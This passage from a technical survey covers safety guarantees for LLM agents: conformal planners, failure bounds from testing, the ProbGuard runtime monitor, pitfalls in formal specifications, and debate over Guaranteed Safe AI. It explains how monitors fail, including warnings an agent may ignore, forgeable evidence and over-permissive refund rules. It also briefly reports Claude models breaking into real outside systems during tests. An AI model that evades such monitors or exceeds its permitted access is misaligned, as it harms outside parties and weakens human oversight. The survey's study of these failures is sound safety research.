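With 50 trials per method, the 76 percent figure is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way, so the theorem is better evidence for the guarantee than the match with the target. The table also shows that the same robot planned correctly in 41 percent of trials without help, so the guarantee applies to the robot and the person together.

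### Later conformal planners

Much of the later work tries to reduce the number of questions. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) fine-tuned a small model, Gemma3-1B, with a training loss that penalizes sets containing a wrong action alongside the right one. The agent had to find and move objects in a grid world by choosing among six actions, and the target was 95 percent.

| Model | Average set size | Steps with help | Missions covered | Missions without help |
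|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.14 | 12.7% | 98.7% | 41.2% |
| CoFineLLM | 1.11 | 9.7% | 98.7% | 49.8% |

The first row has perfect coverage because every set contained all six actions, which left every decision to the person. Coverage alone therefore doesn't measure a planner's usefulness. Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning, and the new loss added a smaller gain.

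Other planners calibrate different parts of the system. According to *CommCP* (2026), *Explore until Confident* applies the multi-step method to determine when robots that answer questions about their surroundings have explored enough. CommCP calibrates the messages that robots send each other. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), a vision-language model checks a robot's proposed actions, and the model's prediction set helps determine whether the robot acts, asks the user or learns a new behavior.

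### When actions change the inputs

Calibration on whole runs works as long as new runs come from the same distribution as the old ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's steps depend on its history, so applying split conformal prediction separately at each step gives no guarantee for the run. Changing the policy is also a problem because it changes the runs. If a taxi starts driving more boldly, other drivers react differently, and the calibration runs no longer represent the traffic it meets.

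In Li's experiments, when a classifier calibrated on one dataset processed network traffic from another, its sets never included the correct category, although in some tests it still ranked that category first 78 percent of the time. Its probabilities had fallen below the threshold, so 96 to 100 percent of the sets were empty, which an operator could at least notice. Coverage stayed high, at 98.1 percent, when Wang and colleagues ran 80 missions with unfamiliar objects and a smaller grid, but no theorem guaranteed this.

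**Adaptive methods** adjust the threshold after every round. Gibbs and Candès introduced the idea in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). The software keeps a working error rate aₜ and updates it by

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + g·(α − eₜ),

where eₜ is 1 if the set missed and 0 otherwise, and g is a step size. With α = 0.1 and g = 0.05, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.045, which makes later sets larger, and a hit raises it by 0.005. Once the working rate reaches zero, the set contains every answer and cannot miss, so the rate never falls far below zero, and for a similar reason it never rises far above 1. Adding up all the updates then shows that after 1,000 rounds the share of misses is within about 2 percentage points of 10 percent, whatever the inputs were.

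*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee because it covers only the average over the stream. A taxi that is right on every ride for nine days and wrong on every ride of the tenth can still meet the promised average. The method also needs the correct answer after each round, which an agent working alone may never get. The method in *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) updates a threshold this way while training the agent's policy. It reaches the target coverage only in the limit, and only if the policy converges.

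**Robust sets** account for the effects of a policy change in advance. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) assumes a known limit on how strongly other agents react to such a change. If the taxi's new policy can shift other cars' paths by at most 2 meters, the planner adds 2 meters to its safety distance, and the guarantee carries over to the new policy. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) instead recalibrates toward a policy whose effects no longer change the data. According to *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), this kind of iterative calibration converges under a contraction condition but does not guarantee coverage after each intermediate update.

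**Reweighting** uses data from a policy already known to be safe. Suppose a car following such a policy has made 1,000 trips: 100 through a tunnel, with 4 breakdowns, and 900 by road, with 9 breakdowns. A new policy would take the tunnel half the time. Each recorded tunnel trip then counts 0.5/0.1 = 5 times and each road trip 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 times, so the new policy's estimated risk is (5·4 + 0.56·9)/1,000, or 2.5 percent, compared with 1.3 percent for the safe policy.

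*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that estimating the risk of many policies this way and deploying the boldest one that looks safe favors policies whose risk the data happen to understate. It also explains that choosing a policy by its prediction sets voids the coverage guarantee of those sets. The paper's method limits how much more often the new policy may take any action than the safe policy does. It uses the safe policy's data to choose this limit, with a correction that keeps the expected harm within the tolerance even for finite samples. In the example, a tolerance of 2 percent would let the new policy use the tunnel on at most a third of rides, before the correction.

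The method requires both policies' action probabilities, which are hard to compute for a language model that reasons in writing before it acts. It also assumes that the environment stays the same, and it cannot permit any action that the safe policy never takes.

### Bounds from testing alone

The simplest statistical guarantee comes from counting independent runs without a failure, and it needs no prediction sets. It generalizes the earlier calculation for a taxi with 100 successful test trips. After n such runs, the upper limit p on the failure rate at 95 percent confidence solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 1,000 such runs, the limit is about 0.3 percent. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), none of 604 cases failed, which gives a limit of about 0.5 percent.

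Each trial is a whole run, so the bound already includes the accumulation of errors over steps. Failures can still be likely in a large deployment. At a failure rate of 0.3 percent, the probability of at least one failure in the next 1,000 runs is 95 percent. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) repeats Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 warning that observing no events does not justify concluding that there is no risk. Showing that fewer than one run in a million fails would take about three million runs without a failure. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related limit: if harmful outputs are rare, a sample may contain none, and the exact binomial method then gives a lower bound of zero on the probability of harm.

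The bound applies only to runs drawn from the same distribution as the test runs. Suppose one customer message in 2,000 makes an agent pay out money it should not. A random test of 1,000 messages has a 61 percent chance of missing the problem, and an attacker who finds such a message can send it every time. The runs must also be independent, and repeating one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero is closer to a single trial.

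Testing the parts of a system separately still takes a large number of trials. Suppose a payment goes wrong only if both the agent and its monitor fail, and each has passed 500 tests. Each failure rate is then below about 0.6 percent. Multiplying the two to get a joint rate below 0.004 percent assumes that the failures are independent. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites a bound from 2020 that does not need this assumption. For this case it gives ln 20/1,000, or 0.3 percent, the same as for 1,000 passed tests of the whole system. Avoiding the assumption is reasonable if the monitor is also a language model, since *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that agents with a shared base model may fail together.

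### ProbGuard

An analyst can use recorded runs to learn how an agent moves from one situation to another, as well as to count failures. The monitor in *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) does this by reducing each situation to a few yes-or-no facts. In the paper's example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on, so the facts include whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. The monitor uses recorded runs to estimate the probability of each transition between these abstract states, which gives a Markov chain. A model checker then computes the probability that the agent, starting from its current state, will stay safe. If this probability falls below a threshold, the monitor either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

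ProbGuard's chain is an estimate, unlike the chains that Gross and colleagues verify. ProbGuard adds one imaginary observation to every physically possible transition. Suppose the agent was in a state 30 times and never moved to the dangerous one of its three possible successors. The estimated probability of that transition is then 1/33, or about 3 percent, instead of zero.

A probably-approximately-correct (PAC) bound limits the error of such estimates. It states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the recorded runs,

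|estimated probability of staying safe − true probability| ≤ ε.

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that the household tasks need between 530 and 100,000 recorded runs. Their experiments used 30 per task, so the bound does not certify the chains they tested. Even if a certified chain predicted a risk of 10 percent, the true risk could still be 20 percent.

The results are therefore experimental. The agent used GPT-4o mini, and the number after each type of response is the threshold for the probability of staying safe.

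| Monitor's response | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warning, 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop, 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop, 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues report that warnings reduced unsafe outcomes by 65.37 percent. The agent kept 80.4 percent of its original 59.38 percent task completion rate, so with warnings it completed fewer than half of all tasks. Dantas and colleagues cite the reduction as evidence for runtime monitoring, but note that it comes from a single household study and that guarantees in this field cover only single steps or short horizons.

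The PAC bound relies on the Markov assumption. If the agent behaves differently when the pot contains oil, and no yes-or-no fact records the oil, the chain can be wrong no matter how many recorded runs it is learned from. The bound also covers only the prediction. A warning is text in the prompt, which the agent may ignore. If the agent does respond, its behavior may no longer match the chain, because ProbGuard learned the chain from earlier runs and does not update it during monitoring.

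## Specifications and world models: what every guarantee assumes

Regret bounds, shields and plan checkers, like ProbGuard's error bound, depend on a formal model that may leave out something important. Each proof is about formal objects, which a person has to connect to a real taxi, customer or bank account.

### The links between a proof and the world

A run is a sequence of events, such as one day of a taxi's trips. Let runs(M, π) be all the runs that are possible when policy π acts in the environment model M. The taxi company, however, operates a system π′ in the real world W. Let φ be the set of runs that satisfy the specification, and G the set of runs that the company and its passengers would accept. A guarantee for every run then depends on the chain

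runs(W, π′) ⊆ runs(M, π′) = runs(M, π) ⊆ φ ⊆ G.

Each link is a separate premise:

- runs(W, π′) ⊆ runs(M, π′): the model matches the world, so anything that can really happen can also happen in M.
- runs(M, π′) = runs(M, π): the system in operation behaves like the one in the proof.
- runs(M, π) ⊆ φ: the proof is valid.
- φ ⊆ G: the specification captures what people want.

A leak in the tank breaks the first link, and a new version of the language model may break the second. A specification that covers only fuel breaks the last link, because it accepts a run in which the taxi drives on the sidewalk. In a regret bound, the loss function serves as the specification, so an agent can have low regret on a loss that doesn't measure what people care about.

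Lean, Storm and VAL mainly ensure that the proof is valid, because they compare formal objects with each other, and W, π′ and G are not formal objects. Lean would accept a proof about a taxi whose tank never leaks even if the real tank leaks. Engineers can come close to ensuring that π and π′ match, for example by looking up recorded actions instead of querying the model again. The other two links depend on measurement, testing and judgment.

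The weakest link limits the whole guarantee. Suppose a proof limits the probability of harm to ε as long as all the premises hold, and each premise fails with some probability. Then

P(harm) ≤ ε + p_world + p_system + p_proof + p_spec.

Suppose ε is one in a million, and there is a 2 percent chance that the model omits something important and a 3 percent chance that the specification is wrong. The bound is then about 5 percent, even if the other premises are certain. Making ε a thousand times smaller would still leave the bound at about 5 percent.

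A guarantee no longer ensures safety when the model leaves out something that can happen, or when the specification accepts something that people would not. Errors in the opposite direction don't threaten safety, but they can make the system less useful. If the model allows for leaks and the real tank never leaks, the guarantee still holds, though the taxi refuels more often than necessary. Similarly, a specification that is too strict may rule out useful behavior.

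### Translating requirements into formal languages

People usually state what they want in ordinary language, and developers increasingly have a language model translate it. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) measured how often such translations into PDDL have the right meaning. The language model received a task description and the domain file, and had to write the problem file. The three domains were stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles.

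Many different files can describe the same problem, so a correct translation may differ from the reference solution. With only two blocks, for example, the goal "block 1 is on block 2" implies that block 2 is on the table. The benchmark's algorithm first adds all such implied facts to both goals. It then searches for a renaming of the objects that makes the two problems identical.

Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4o wrote well-formed files in 96.1 percent of cases and solvable ones in 94.4 percent, but only 24.8 percent had the right meaning. The best fine-tuned model, Gemma 2 27B, reached 34.2 percent. Many errors were object types the domain files do not use, and accuracy rose considerably when the evaluation ignored them. The models had probably seen other versions of these domains during pretraining.

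These figures are for models from 2024, but Dantas and colleagues still use them as their main evidence that specification is the bottleneck. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on about 60 problems from the same benchmark.

| Model | Year of test | Right meaning at first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 24.8% |
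| Gemma 2 27B, fine-tuned | 2024 | 34.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2026 | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 93.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2026 | 96.7% |

After a round of automatic repairs, all 60 of Opus 4.7's files had the right meaning. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with an error rate as high as 5 percent. GPT-4.1 mini did no better than GPT-4o, so a developer who picks a small model to save money may still get GPT-4o's error rate.

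The remaining errors are hard to notice. All 59 of GPT-5.5's final files passed the parser, the planner, the plan validator and a language-model critic, yet four had the wrong meaning. Rosa and colleagues also checked by hand 24 verdicts from runs in which GPT-4.1 mini was the critic. It had accepted 9 of 17 faithful translations and 3 of 7 unfaithful ones, so its approval was almost no evidence that a translation was faithful.

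The taxi's fuel level requires a version of PDDL that supports numbers, and the results there are much less clear. On 60 problems with numbers or durations, GPT-5.5's final files matched the reference exactly in 7 to 13 percent of cases and Opus 4.7's in 22 to 25 percent, although nearly all of the files led to valid plans. A file can have the right meaning without matching the reference exactly. On the problems about blocks, balls and tiles, all of Opus 4.7's repaired files were correct, but only 77 percent matched exactly. Nobody has counted how many of the mismatches on the numerical problems change the meaning.

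Some requests cannot be translated correctly because the formal vocabulary lacks the terms they need. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, collected 90 goals from employees of their company, most of whom had never used PDDL. Half of the goals could not be expressed, and the correct answer was to say so. Six models from 2025 answered correctly in 92 to 96 percent of cases, but each wrote a formal goal for two to four of the 45 inexpressible requests. A planner would then pursue a formal goal that differs from the request, and a plan checker would confirm that the plan reaches that formal goal.

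In all these tests, the language model received a correct domain file with the rules for every action, so it had to write the goal but not the rules of M. *PDDLCoder* (2026) introduces a harder test in which the language model must also infer those rules.

### A rule that permits too much

Suppose a shop's manual states that the agent must get a manager's approval before it issues a refund. A plausible translation into LTL is

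¬refund W approval,

which has the same form as the booking rule in MENTOR. The formula passes the obvious tests, since it forbids a refund without approval and permits one afterwards. But once the first approval has arrived, it permits any number of refunds. If the manager meant that every refund needs its own approval, the correct formula is

(¬refund W approval) ∧ G (refund → X (¬refund W approval)).

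The second part resets the rule after each refund. The two formulas disagree about the following run.

| Step | Event | First formula | Second formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The manager approves a refund of 20 euros | obeyed | obeyed |
| 2 | The agent refunds 20 euros | obeyed | obeyed |
| 3 | The agent refunds 5,000 euros | obeyed | violated |

A monitor that enforces the first formula would allow the third step, and a proof that the monitor works correctly would still be valid. Neither formula specifies the amount, so even the second would allow the agent to get approval for 20 euros and then refund 5,000.

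The manual's sentence leaves unclear whether one approval can cover several refunds, so even a perfect translator would need clarification. NL2Spec, a tool from 2023, has the user clarify ambiguous requirements. Dantas and colleagues report that its translations into LTL were correct in 44.4 to 86.11 percent of cases, depending on how it resolved ambiguities. Other tools use dialogue to clarify rules with measured quantities, or split a long requirement into simpler parts before translating it.

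Dantas and colleagues also suggest checking candidate translations against each other. Software can search for a run on which two candidates disagree, such as the one in the table, and ask the manager whether to allow it. The manager can answer without knowing any logic. However, the search finds only differences between the candidates, so if none of them mentions the amount, no question about it will come up. Dantas and colleagues therefore recommend treating a specification like program code, with version control, tests and review by a second person.

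A correct formula can still fail because of how software feeds events to it. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* that a single tool call often makes several facts true at once. For example, it may move a patient's record and open a channel to another hospital. If the monitor logs these facts as successive steps, its time limits shift without an error message.

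### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving advanced AI systems quantitative safety guarantees by combining three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The taxi experiment by Gross and colleagues has the same structure on a small scale, with an MDP as the world model, a PCTL formula as the specification and Storm as the verifier. The proposal extends this structure to powerful systems that act in the open world.

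Critics have focused on the world model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal only moves the problem to showing that the world model matches reality closely enough. He would rather spend the time on threat modeling, listing what could go wrong and working on it directly. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, software could hardly obtain models and initial data accurate enough to prove strong guarantees about the real world.

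Dickson also says most supporters believe that proofs can ensure a failure rate of zero. In a reply to his essay, Martinez Suñe calls this inaccurate. The specification may contain probabilities of harm, and a procedure that computes a bound on such a probability with a known rate of convergence also counts as a verifier.

This reply answers the objection about zero failures but not the one about the world model, because the probabilities still come from M. As in Baheri and Wei's theorem, a total error of up to η in each state's transition probabilities can raise the probability of harm within T steps by as much as Tη/2. With η = 0.001, the maximum increase is 1 percentage point over 20 steps and 100 percentage points over 2,000. A world model that is good enough for a short task can therefore be useless for a year of operation, although the actual error may be far smaller than this worst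 case.

Supporters can avoid estimating probabilities by using a sound overapproximation, a model that allows everything the world could do and possibly more. Physical limits sometimes make this practical. A taxi that brakes at 7 meters per second squared takes about 1.2 seconds to stop from 30 kilometers per hour. If no pedestrian moves faster than 3 meters per second, a sideways distance of 3.6 meters ensures that the taxi stops before anyone can step in front of it. At 10 kilometers per hour, 1.2 meters is enough. But a model that allows more behavior restricts the taxi more. Some people can run at 10 meters per second, and allowing for them raises the distance at 30 kilometers per hour to 12 meters, which few streets have room for.

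No comparable limit is known for what a person might do after reading a message. If the model allows every possible reaction, any email could lead to harm, and only an agent that never writes would satisfy the specification. A commenter raised this objection to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a published defense of the approach, and asked for a sketch of a sound overapproximation of human psychology. The commenter also considered using such systems only for tasks whose results software can fully verify, and asked what share of economically valuable work that would be. Nobody seems to have a reliable estimate of that share.

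Software is a more favorable case because engineers have already described in detail how the machines that run it behave. Another commenter, skeptical of most of the plan, thought its ideas for securing software were worth keeping.

Some supporters argue that powerful adversaries make proof necessary, since an attacker may try every available path, and that AI will make formal methods take much less work. The second prediction has held up well for proofs, which language models now write at research level. But making proofs easier to write does not make a world model more accurate, and an adversary will look for exactly the events the model leaves out. A wrong assumption can also do harm without an attacker. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests because their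 instructions described a simulation while a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

Developers can at least measure how much a decision depends on guesses in the model. In *YUKTI*, Mishra (2026) treats every number a language model invents for a decision problem as an assumption with a range of possible values. Software redraws the numbers many times and counts how often a plan is feasible and no other plan beats it on the stated objectives. In a test with deliberately wrong models, choosing plans this way cut average regret by more than 90 percent compared with relying on a single set of numbers. Some draws can also replace the assumed form of a relationship with an alternative, so the count can cover errors in a model's structure. Mishra found that the method's regret certificate becomes too optimistic when early actions affect much later ones.

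### The 2026 systematic review

None of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed describes a method with all five properties they looked for: soundness, completeness, scalability, semantic grounding (roughly, that the formal statement keeps the meaning of the requirement) and preserved usefulness. They also rated the evidence for nine main claims on GRADE, a four-level scale from medicine. Seven claims, including the one based on the τ-Bench study, received the lowest rating, "very low", which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures.

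The other two claims received a "moderate" rating. One is that none of 16 agents scored above 60 percent on a broad safety benchmark, and the other is that more than 90 percent of translations into LTL are well formed. Dantas and colleagues start every claim at the top of the scale and subtract a level for each weakness. GRADE's own rules start observational studies two levels lower, so the ratings are more likely to be too high than too low.

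The figure of 24.8 to 34.2 percent for translations into PDDL is among the claims rated as having very low certainty, and later results for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 support that rating. The argument that specification is a bottleneck now depends more on numerical problems, ambiguous requests and missing rules than on this figure.

The sample has gaps. A single reviewer selected the studies. When three raters repeated the search in September 2026, they agreed well with each other but found 11 relevant papers that are not in the review. The original search missed ten of them, including ShieldAgent, and the eleventh appeared after that search closed. The raters also judged three of the 38 studies to be outside the review's scope.

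Work from 2026 outside the sample comes closer to combining the five properties. The robust shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues are provably sound and optimal, which covers usefulness and a form of completeness. But these guarantees hold only for finite models, and the shields take the formula as given. ContrAgent kept nearly all of an agent's usefulness on SOPBench, but a person still has to confirm that its contracts match the company's policy.

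The monitor by Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues blocked every attack in three simulated settings, including casualty evacuation, with no observed false alarms. The agent still reached a permitted outcome in about four of five episodes with a refused action, which is far more encouraging than the τ-Bench result. But the team found that the assurance fails if the list of tools is incomplete or if someone can forge the evidence the monitor relies on.

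The review's conclusion therefore still holds, but better algorithms could change only part of it. No algorithm can prove semantic grounding, the link φ ⊆ G, because G exists only in people's judgments. Researchers can measure how often translations go wrong and reduce that rate, as they have for small planning problems. Soundness, completeness and scalability are formal properties, and the obstacle to combining them is computational. The hardness results for verifying neural networks concern the worst case, so a method could still have all three properties on the problems that matter in practice.
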